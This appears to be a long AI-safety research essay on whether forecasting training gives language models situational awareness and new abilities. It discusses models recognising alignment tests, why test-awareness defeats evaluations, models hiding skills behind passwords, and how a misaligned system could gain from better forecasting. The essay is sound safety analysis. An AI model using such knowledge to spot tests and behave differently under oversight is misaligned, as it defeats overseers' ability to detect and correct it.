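Researchers have rarely tested how well an AI system predicts a real person's response to the system's own move, which is the ability that matters most here. Jiang and Wang (2026) reviewed 113 works on AI that models other agents in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*. Among the 25 that used language models, they found no experiment that scored a forecast of a real person's response to a move chosen by the system or the experimenter. Some works tested whether a model knew what someone currently believed, and others tested whether a negotiation went well. *DialToM*, a 2026 benchmark, comes closer by asking models to forecast how a conversation will continue, but Jiang and Wang point out that it uses recorded dialogue.

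As with other conditional forecasts, a model could learn from recorded conversations that concessions come before agreements without learning whether a concession makes agreement more likely. Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that avoids this problem. At a chosen point in a negotiation, the model would state the probability that the other person accepts after each of two possible messages, one offering a concession and the other restating the offer with a reason. The experimenters would send one of the messages at random and calculate the Brier score of the forecast for that message.

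The review covers only a sample of the field. It found two studies that meet the standard, one about a tutoring game and one about trust in robots. In the tutoring study, a model that predicted learners' responses better led to worse teaching decisions, so predicting people better might not make a system better at handling them.

Nobody appears to have measured whether training a model to forecast world events makes it better at modelling minds. The tests of OpenForecaster outside forecasting used factual and exam questions, which don't test the ability to model minds. The nearest evidence comes from training on negotiation itself. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that reached an average score comparable to GPT-5.2's after training on six kinds of negotiation and coordination. Training on one kind of interaction helped with others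 that had a similar structure, but some combinations made performance worse.

If forecasting training carries over in the same way, it should help most with predicting leaders who are reacting to one another, and least with predicting an overseer who is reacting to the system, because a forecaster never has to make a move and see how someone responds. Researchers could check this fairly easily by having AlphaBet and GLM-4.5-Air without forecasting training play the same games against adaptive opponents, and then take the negotiation test that Jiang and Wang propose.

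## Forecasting questions about AI developers and situational awareness

Forecasting questions about AI companies are the ones most likely to improve a model's situational awareness, because answering them well requires knowledge of how developers train, test and release models, and the model answering may be one of those models. Without situational awareness, a model gains little from being able to predict how overseers will react, because it does not recognize that it has any.

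### One question about a release

Suppose someone asks a forecaster on 1 June 2026 whether Anthropic will release another Claude Opus model by 31 July. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. The instructions that Ye and colleagues give to models in Forecast-Dojo include a formula for such cases. If something happened *k* times in the past *n* months, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next *t* months is roughly

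$$1-e^{-kt/n}$$

With three releases in four months and two months left, the formula gives 78%.

To improve on this, the forecaster needs to know more about Anthropic and its circumstances. Much of that would also be useful to a misaligned system:

| Knowledge | Use in the forecast | Use to a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's habits | How often it releases models, and whether it announces them first | How soon a newer model may replace it |
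| Tests before release | How long testing takes | What a test is likely to look like |
| Safety policy and law | Which test results would delay a release | Which test results would lead to restrictions |
| Rivals | Whether competition might hurry the release | When the developer may cut testing short |
| The present date | How much time is left | Whether its information about its developer is out of date |

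Knowledge of the tests is the most worrying, because developers rely on tests to find out whether a model is misaligned. A forecaster might also follow news about testing to predict delays. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

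Forecasting whether Anthropic will change its safety policy requires similar knowledge, but the rules matter more. A good forecaster would know that version 3.1 of the policy took effect on 2 April 2026 and what prompted the earlier revisions.

Forecast-Dojo instructs the model to treat the forecast date as today, although the events were over before training began. The model therefore does well by accepting the date it is given, and gets no reward for working out the real one.

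### What a reward can store

Developers could train a model on the Opus question with reinforcement learning, but the score itself would give the model very little information about Anthropic. On average, the outcome of a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss. The model couldn't learn a detailed fact from the score, such as how many weeks Anthropic spends on testing.

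But the reward can strengthen the model's use of facts it already has. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and three of them give a lower probability because testing takes several weeks. If the deadline passes without a release, those three score best. Training then makes the model more likely to use facts about testing on this question and similar ones. After many such questions, its reasoning might start to include tests and safety rules when nobody has mentioned them.

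Training on written examples can store much more. Ye and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-235B, answer Forecast-Dojo questions, then trained the smaller Qwen3-30B to reproduce its reasoning and use of the research tools. The smaller model's Brier score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749, slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability. A model trained this way learns to write what the larger model wrote, including anything about AI companies.

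### From facts about AI to "this is about me"

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two parts of situational awareness. One is a general understanding of how developers train, test and use the model. The other is a running copy's ability to identify its present circumstances, especially whether it is in a test. Questions about Anthropic mainly exercise the general understanding. A model from another company could answer them as well as Claude could, without using any information about itself.

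To recognize a test from facts learned in training, a model would have to combine the fact that Anthropic runs the test with the fact that it is an Anthropic model, and then notice that its current task resembles the test. Berglund and colleagues studied part of this process in 2023. They trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, one of which answered in German. When a prompt later addressed a model as that chatbot, it could answer in German, although its training included no examples of the chatbot doing so. They called this use of facts that are in the training data but not in the prompt out-of-context reasoning. It worked only when the training text described the chatbots in many different wordings. Thousands of forecasting questions about the same few companies would also repeat facts in different wordings, though few would describe how a particular model should behave.

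Forecasting rarely rewards a model for knowing what it is, but questions about its own developer can. For example, if Anthropic trained a new Opus model on questions about Opus releases, recognising itself as the new Opus would give the model good evidence that another Opus release was coming.

A model can also benefit from knowing how its developers chose the questions, whatever the subject. Ye and colleagues removed events for which the market's average probability for the actual outcome was above about 95%. This filter would usually remove a 97% favourite that won but keep one that lost. A model therefore scores better on this set if it trusts strong favourites less than it should elsewhere. It could learn to do this without knowing why, or it could work it out by reasoning about its own training.

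### How often forecasting sets ask about AI

Ye and colleagues don't break down Forecast-Dojo's 1,568 events by subject. Other question sets are broken down this way, but they include AI under science and technology. That category makes up 45 of 334 questions (13%) in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), and 6 of 113 (5%) in the Metaculus tournament set used in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The much larger set in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) has 489 questions on science and technology, less than 5% of the total, and 6,163 on politics and governance.

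Many of these questions probably have nothing to do with AI. One of the six in the Metaculus set was about whether Starlink's website would list Lesotho as a country with service. But some AI questions may be in other categories, such as business for a company's revenue or politics for a new law.

Questions about AI are therefore probably a small part of what today's forecasters train on. For instance, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on answers to questions about 1,028 Forecast-Dojo events. If 5% of those events were about science and technology, and all of that 5% were about AI, the training set would include only about 50 AI events.

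This could change quickly, because the future of AI is one of the subjects that builders of forecasting tools most want help with. Chandak and colleagues paid about four cents per question to make questions from news articles, so 5,000 questions about AI companies would cost only roughly $210 at that rate.

### Predicting the results of AI research

Some researchers already train models to predict the results of AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model pairs of research ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), and asked which would do better on standard tests. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, and tested it on 1,585 later pairs. The system could also search for earlier papers.

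Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%, but raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo's only from 45.0% to 53.7%. This suggests that a model must already know a good deal about recent AI research to gain as much from the training. An answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 64.4% right, while groups of five expert researchers, deciding by majority vote, got 48.9%. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, the human score rose to 60.0%, two pairs behind the system. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, whose results it could not have found online. This is the cleanest test of prediction, but it used only 35 ideas.

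Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on a similar task. It chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, the main test used ideas from the same years as the training set, so it did not strictly measure prediction of future results. A version trained to explain its choices was right 71.35% of the time. In the 2025 study, training GPT-4.1 on its own explanations gave no improvement. The most accurate predictors in both studies therefore gave no reasons that a human could check.

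Newer models can do some of this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had three AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs. The researchers then asked five models to predict the program's new score after each change, and analysed 269 of the results. In the table, *R*² is the share of variation that the predictions and results have in common, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect fit).

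| Model | *R*² | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

All five models underestimated how much a change would matter. When a change produced a large improvement, even Opus 5.5 typically predicted only about 60% of it. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would still give about 70% of the benefit of choosing the best one. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first but can't replace the experiments.

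A misaligned system could use this skill to make itself or its successors more capable, or to judge which safety methods are likely to work against it. The same skill would help safety researchers avoid wasting time on methods that fail. The skill has less to do with situational awareness, because predicting whether a small model will learn faster with a different setting doesn't require the predictor to know anything about itself.

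### How well models recognise tests

Kovařík and colleagues use an example to show why it matters whether a model can recognise tests. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new coding assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and will release the assistant only if it behaves well in all of them. If a misaligned assistant would misbehave at random in 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. After 1,000 good results, the chance that the assistant is misaligned is therefore less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could always recognise a test and behave well in it, the chance would still be 50% after those results.

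The example also works for a misaligned assistant that recognises only some tests. Suppose it behaves well in those and misbehaves in 1% of the others:

| Share of tests it recognises | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 47% |

A large set of tests can remain informative when a model recognises half of them, but is much less informative when the model recognises 90%. Small improvements in recognising tests therefore matter most in models that are already good at it.

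Researchers have measured this ability for several years. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, covers seven components of situational awareness, including telling tests from real use in short pieces of text. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues described models' scores on such benchmarks as non-trivial but not particularly impressive.

Later studies use whole conversations and report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts, and up to 0.95 on those where a model acted as an agent.

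*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests and more varied examples of real use. The 12 models it tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each did better than the same company's older models. Today's best models are newer still, so they can probably do better. The scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts differ.

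These scores may overstate how often a model would notice a test in practice, because Li and colleagues asked each model directly. They may also understate the ability if a model concealed it, which nobody has ruled out. The writing style of the model in a transcript also affects the result. Every judge rated Claude's conversations as more like real use, so a study that takes its real examples from one company and its tests from another could be misleading.

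Models also sometimes say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 20% of the time early in its training and 80% by the end. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The difference may come from the evaluations rather than the models.

A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it has detected a test. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that differed between tests and ordinary conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the strength of the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention one.

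Heidari and colleagues could examine successive stages of training for two of these models, both versions of Olmo. The pattern was already there after pretraining on text, before anyone had trained the models to be assistants. It became clearer when developers trained them on example answers, and then stayed stable. However, the tests were mostly exam-style questions and the ordinary conversations came from real chats, so the pattern in the earliest stage might show only that the models could tell these two kinds of text apart.

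Reinforcement learning can increase this kind of reasoning further. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that its model o3 had reasoned more and more about how tasks were scored and overseen during a stage of training aimed only at capability, before any safety training. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, which also appeared in tasks where the length of o3's reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI has seen the same trend in more recent models.

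Forecasting training could have this effect even without any questions about AI. Forecast-Dojo's instructions, for example, tell the model that a proper scoring rule will grade its answers. But a forecaster has less to gain from thinking about its grader than a model graded by people, because its score depends on what happened in the world and its best strategy is to report honest probabilities. The main exceptions come from flaws in the question set, such as leaked answers or the removal of strong favourites.

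Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it can vary independently. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Li and colleagues summarise other experiments that changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal patterns linked to recognising tests. These findings are compatible if the internal patterns influence behaviour more than the model's statements do.

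### Do models already have these facts?

One reply to the worry about forecasting questions on AI developers is that models can learn the same facts elsewhere. Pretraining text includes AI companies' policies, reports on their models, and research papers about testing. A model with web search can also look up facts it has not memorised, including news from after its training.

The newest evidence on predicting research supports this reply. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to rank possible changes to AI systems by how much they would help. Adding records of past experiments on the same system to the prompt, without any training, raised the average correlation between its rankings and the true ones from 0.506 to 0.774. In one set of experiments, even the weakest of 13 models did better with the records than the strongest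 did without them.

In the 2025 study, by contrast, leading models did no better than guessing, even when they could search for papers. GPT-4.1 did better only after Wen and colleagues trained it on past results. The newer models may make better use of what they read, and the records were also more relevant than the papers because they described experiments on the same system. Either way, a capable model with the right documents may now need little special training.

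Search can't fully replace stored knowledge. Developers can record a model's searches and would have reason to be suspicious if a coding assistant suddenly looked up its own safety tests, whereas using stored knowledge leaves no such record. Stored knowledge also remains available when developers run the model without internet access. And search supplies facts more readily than habits of thought. A model may have read everything about Anthropic's tests without ever thinking of them while it writes code, and practice on AI questions might change that.

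Another reply is that overseers need answers to these questions most. An official deciding whether to delay a law needs to know when much stronger models are likely to arrive, and a safety team needs to know which of its methods will work. A forecaster that was good at everything except AI would not help them with these decisions, which could reduce the risk.

This is a strong argument for asking AI systems such questions, but a weaker one for training general-purpose models on them. A forecaster trained on elections, strikes and company announcements might predict a model release quite well if given the relevant documents with the question. Developers could also train a separate forecaster on AI questions and not use it for other work. They could leave out the questions that require the most detail about tests and monitoring, and keep those about chip sales, prices and new laws. These precautions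 would be worthwhile only if training on AI questions noticeably affects situational awareness, which an experiment could measure.

### An experiment with matched models

Researchers could train several copies of one open model, such as GLM-4.5-Air, for the same length of time, changing only the questions. Forecast-Dojo's public training set would provide most of the questions, but Forecast-Dojo probably contains too few about AI, so the researchers could make those from news articles.

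| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Untrained | No forecasting training |
| General | Forecasting questions, none about AI |
| AI | The same, with a fifth replaced by questions about AI developers |
| Medicines | The same, with a fifth replaced by questions about drug companies |
| Reading | The general questions, plus the news articles behind the AI questions as ordinary text |

Drug companies are a useful comparison because they also test their products, follow safety rules and race against rivals. If the AI copy became better at recognising tests than the general copy, the medicines copy would show whether practice on any closely regulated industry had the same effect. The reading copy would show whether the effect came from the facts in the articles or from the reward for using them.

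The researchers would then give every copy a set of questions about language models and about itself, followed by the transcripts in EvalDetectBench. They should do this both with and without search. If the AI copy had an advantage only without search, the other copies would be getting the same knowledge from the web. The researchers should also check whether each copy behaves differently in tests and in realistic use, since a copy can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

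A further comparison would test more directly whether the model recognizes that facts about AI apply to itself. One group of copies of GLM would train on questions about its developer, Z.ai, and another on equally difficult questions about other AI companies. If only the first group became better at identifying its own situation, that would suggest that the model had connected the questions with itself.

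The experiment would have to be fairly large. With EvalDetectBench's 746 transcripts, a score of about 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, and two identically trained copies may score differently by chance. The researchers would therefore need several copies of each kind, and more transcripts to detect a small effect. A null result from a model like GLM-4.5-Air might not apply to stronger models, which may be better at connecting facts about AI with their own situation.

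Finally, the researchers should compare how well the copies answer new forecasting questions about AI. If the general copy did as well as the AI copy, developers could leave AI questions out of training without giving overseers worse forecasts. If the general copy did much worse, but both were equally good at recognising tests, developers would have little reason to leave those questions out. The choice would be harder if the AI copy was better at both forecasting and recognising tests. Developers would then have to decide whether the better forecasts were worth making their own tests less reliable, and could reasonably confine such a model to answering overseers' questions.

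## New ability versus better access to existing ability

The objection's third premise is that improving AI forecasting benefits the AI system as well as its users. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's 2024 essay on AI for epistemics, disputes this for some improvements. He distinguishes giving a model new abilities from elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or light training to get a model to use an ability it already has. An ability is latent if the model has it but its users have not yet managed to elicit it.

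Suppose a model can predict very well how a regulator would react to a threat, but gives vague answers when people ask because its training didn't reward good ones. If the model were misaligned, it could already use that skill in its own plans, so a prompt that draws out better answers doesn't make it more dangerous. Overseers learn what the model can do, and can use the skill to supervise other AI systems or get advice on reducing the risk. Finnveden thinks the risk of an AI takeover comes largely from latent abilities, so he is much keener on eliciting them than on making models more capable.

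The argument assumes that the model can use its latent abilities at any time. That is true of an ability the model deliberately withholds, or one it doesn't show because its training gave it no reason to. But an ability can also be latent because it is unreliable. A chess player, for example, may find strong moves only when someone reminds her to look for checks. Making such an ability more reliable makes the model more capable, whatever goals it is pursuing.

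### Knowledge that people can't reach

Latent abilities lower what Forethought calls "aligned capabilities", the share of an AI's knowledge that its developers can use. The stock-market predictor from the same essay is an extreme case. It might have learned that a chipmaker's shares fall after certain officials meet, while its developers see only a prediction that the price will be lower tomorrow. They can trade on the prediction, but they can't ask which officials matter or use the answer to write better export rules. If the predictor had goals and could plan, it could use everything it had learned.

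Finnveden thinks this gap would be a problem even if no AI tried to take over. People can train an AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as building a powerful technology. It is much harder to train one to predict correctly whether releasing that technology will cause a catastrophe.

Language models have some knowledge that people can't easily get out of them. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that they consistently hold more facts internally than they express. In extreme cases, a model "perfectly knows" an answer but is very unlikely to write it even once in many attempts. This looks more like unreliable knowledge than withheld knowledge, and the model might have just as much trouble using it in its own plans.

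People can sometimes extract such knowledge without making the AI any stronger. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it outputs moves without explaining them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from it and showed examples to four top grandmasters, who became better at solving positions of that kind while AlphaZero itself did not improve. This would be harder with the stock predictor, because a theory about officials and share prices is harder to test than a chess move.

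Some forecasting tools would resemble the stock predictor more than others. Finnveden expects a system that forecasts the next day's news to rely on rules of thumb that are hard to put into words, because there is enough data to train it directly on that task. There is less data for forecasts 1–12 months ahead, so developers would have to find out which kinds of reasoning work and teach those to the system. People could then read much of what it had learned.

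Finnveden accepts that forecasting work will both add new ability and help people draw out ability the AI already has. He expects it to somewhat reduce the ability that people can't draw out, but he isn't fully confident. Even if he is right, the AI could still become more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI can use 100 units of knowledge and its developers can use 40 of them. If forecasting work raises these numbers to 110 and 70, the knowledge that developers can't use shrinks from 60 units to 40, but a misaligned AI has 10 more units than before.

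### Sorting the methods

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to elicit an ability: prompting a model, with or without a scaffold, and fine-tuning it for the task. Forecasting projects use both, along with question sets and heavier training.

| Method | Does it change the model? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | Better access |
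| Scaffold | No | Better access, plus information from search |
| Question set used as a test | No | Overseers learn what the model can do |
| Light fine-tuning | Slightly | Usually better access |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | Yes | Disputed |

A question set can also serve as training data, and its effect then depends on the kind of training.

It is hard to tell from test scores whether fine-tuning has taught a model something, because a latent ability and a missing one can look identical beforehand. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs. Just before the model learns from each example, they record its surprise at the right answer, in bits. A model that gave the right answer a 50% chance has a surprise of one bit. If ℓ*ᵢ* is the surprise at example *i* and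 *L* is the finished model's average surprise at new examples, the information absorbed from *n* examples is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL$$

Suppose training on 1,000 examples lowers two models' surprise from one bit per example to 0.2 bits. The first model reaches 0.2 after only ten examples, so it absorbs 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. The second improves steadily throughout training and absorbs about 400 bits. The first model probably had the skill already, even though both models have the same scores before and after training.

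*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and sometimes takes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10–100 randomly chosen parameters can give up to half the benefit of full fine-tuning. The developers of a forecaster that learns from written examples could calculate the same measure from their training records to see how much information training had added.

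Elicitation is most clearly useful to overseers when a model is withholding an ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. Many methods worked on multiple-choice questions, but on open-ended coding problems, only methods involving further training could recover the skill from the models that hid it best. Overseers who want to know how well a model can forecast may therefore have to train it, which they can do on a copy that they delete after the test.

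### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

OpenForecaster and AlphaBet both learned to forecast through reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new reasoning ability or makes existing ability more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and uses a measure called pass@*k*. A model makes *k* attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is right. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, then

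$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes rare successes more common, the base model (the model before this training) should match the trained model when both get enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a base model catches up with its version trained by reinforcement learning, and often overtakes it, when both get many attempts at each problem. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't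 seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the improvement, using 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. They let the base version of Qwen3-4B write the answers, but substituted the trained version's choice wherever the two models' preferred next words or word fragments differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it produced 90.5% of the benefit of training. Making the base model start every answer with "Alright", as the trained one did, produced 35% of the benefit. With many more attempts per problem, the results were:

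| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base with the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

By 256 attempts, the trained model's advantage had disappeared and the mixture did better than the trained model. The trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its own results suggest, although Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show it had learned new ways to reason.

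Training can also improve a model with a tiny change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school-level problems from 76% to 91% by adjusting 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. A new method of reasoning seems unlikely to fit in so little space. However, the model may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would leave it less to learn.

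Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can build abilities that the base model practically lacks. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to shorten strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. They then gave it problems that it could solve within the length limit only by combining several steps into one. On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

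They then taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one step at a time, and again set problems that were too long for this method. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts at four increasing levels of difficulty. Before, it had rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that its training had never required. In the experiment with letters, this kind of learning depended on pretraining that included runs of shortening steps, so reinforcement learning was building on what the model had already learned.

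Whether training gives a model a new ability can also depend on the reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a puzzle language in which Qwen3-4B solved nothing in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. When they gave partial credit first and then switched to rewarding complete solutions, the model had almost no success for about 450 more training steps, then suddenly improved and eventually solved the whole test set.

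Both sets of results could be right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2–10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the share solved on the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised the share solved within 128 attempts by up to 42%, provided the training problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are difficult but still solvable.

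*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to forecasting, using questions that a model has to research with a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, training raised the number solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100. The trained model solved five questions that the base model couldn't and lost one, which could easily be due to chance. When simpler search questions are included, it gained ten and lost two, which is less likely to be due to chance. The improvement came mostly from using the search results better, which was also the main source of AlphaBet's improvement.

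Pass@*k* doesn't work for forecasting itself, because a model that answers "yes" on some attempts and "no" on others will pass every yes-or-no question without being able to forecast anything. In Forecast-Dojo, training improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score by 0.105, and a scaffold improved it by 0.060 without changing the model. As a rough estimate, better access therefore gave more than half as much improvement as training, although the scaffold may have helped in different ways.

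### Reliability is useful to a misaligned system

A misaligned system gains from reinforcement learning even if the training only makes existing ability more reliable. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can pick out the right answer. Mathematicians can often check a solution, but a system planning to deceive its overseers may be able to check a plan only by trying it.

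Suppose such a plan requires three correct judgments in a row. If the system gets each one right 26.1% of the time, the rate at which Yue and colleagues' model solved mathematics problems before training, the plan works 1.8% of the time. At 42.5%, the model's rate after training, it works 7.7% of the time. The plan becomes about four times as likely to succeed, even though the training added no new ability by the pass@*k* measure.

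Finnveden's argument is therefore strongest for withheld abilities, and for prompts and tests that don't change the model. It gives little reassurance about reinforcement learning, which makes the model itself more reliable whether or not it teaches new reasoning. Developers who want the benefit of elicitation without changing the model could improve the scaffold instead. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to roughly nine months of model progress.

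### How better access turns into new ability

A scaffold doesn't change the model, but if people let an AI agent use one to break down questions, search for evidence and average several forecasts, a misaligned agent can do the same for a question of its own. Overseers can record what the agent asks, and they can take the scaffold away. Removing it offers less protection against an agent that can write and run code, because a scaffold is only software and instructions, and the agent could build another.

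Developers can also train elicited skills into later models. They can run a model in a good scaffold, save its reasoning and forecasts, and train the next model to produce them without the scaffold. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems a model could solve. Published forecasts with detailed reasoning are therefore possible training data, and published question sets and training methods could also help developers train later models.

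Finnveden's criteria for useful projects make it harder to avoid adding new ability. In the Forethought essay, Finnveden favours work that will still matter when models are much larger, such as automatically generating huge numbers of forecasting questions, and values benchmarks partly because they inspire people to improve their systems. Prompts written for one model are closer to pure elicitation but soon become obsolete. The projects with the most lasting effect are often the most likely to add to what models can do. Methods for getting honest answers out of a model may be an exception, because they could last without making the model a better forecaster.

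Finally, better elicitation can speed up AI research, and faster research produces models with more latent ability. Finnveden accepts this downside but considers it indirect. He expects developers could build dangerous models by fairly straightforward scaling and tinkering, so better reasoning from today's models wouldn't bring them much closer. But better advice could prevent the "unforced errors" that he blames for most of the risk. To limit the downside, he would concentrate on neglected subjects such as forecasting and avoid skills that companies already have strong reasons to improve, such as coding.

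Finnveden's reply is weaker if AI systems do much of the research themselves, because getting more out of them then speeds up the research directly. Forecasting is also less separate from AI research than his advice assumes. Bansal and colleagues found that models can already help researchers choose which experiments to run. A tool for predicting elections would help little with that choice, so his reply works better for political forecasting than for forecasting the results of AI experiments.

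## Whether these abilities arrive with general capability anyway

The objection's fourth premise is that dedicated work made AI systems good at forecasting and strategy sooner than they would otherwise have been. A common reply is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so forecasting companies are only selling early access to abilities that everyone will soon have. This reply combines three claims: that forecasting and strategy improve as models improve, that dedicated work adds little to this, and that general progress soon overtakes whatever it adds.

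Someone could accept that these skills improve as models do, but reject the other two claims, that dedicated work adds little and that its benefit doesn't last. Children swim faster as they grow, but swimming lessons still make a large difference, and the benefit lasts as the children get taller. Dedicated work on AI keeps its value only if developers can carry it over to the next model.

Suppose a general model has a Brier score of 0.130 (lower is better) and each year's new version lowers it by 0.016. Dedicated work then lowers the score by 0.011, the margin by which FutureSearch's stronger forecaster beat Claude Opus 4.6.

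| System | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| Improvement that works only with today's model | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Improvement that carries over to each new model | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.087 |

If the improvement works only with today's model, general models overtake the specialised system after 0.011 ÷ 0.016 = 0.69 years, or about eight months. If it also works with later models, the specialised system stays about eight months ahead. General models still eventually reach any given level of skill, but the best forecaster available at any time is better than it would have been without the improvement.

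### How fast forecasting improves with the models

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) estimated the yearly rate of 0.016 from the ForecastBench scores of the best models since 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131 after adjusting for question difficulty. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. These were general models with simple prompts and no access to news, so scaffolds can't explain the improvement.

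The rate probably understates how much the models' own judgment improved. On questions from prediction markets, some models copied the market price they had seen. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. A model that copies prices can't get much better than the market. Bastani and colleagues found that models that had not seen the prices improved by 0.036 a year on market questions, compared with 0.015 for models that had. These results are good evidence that forecasting improves from one general model to the next.

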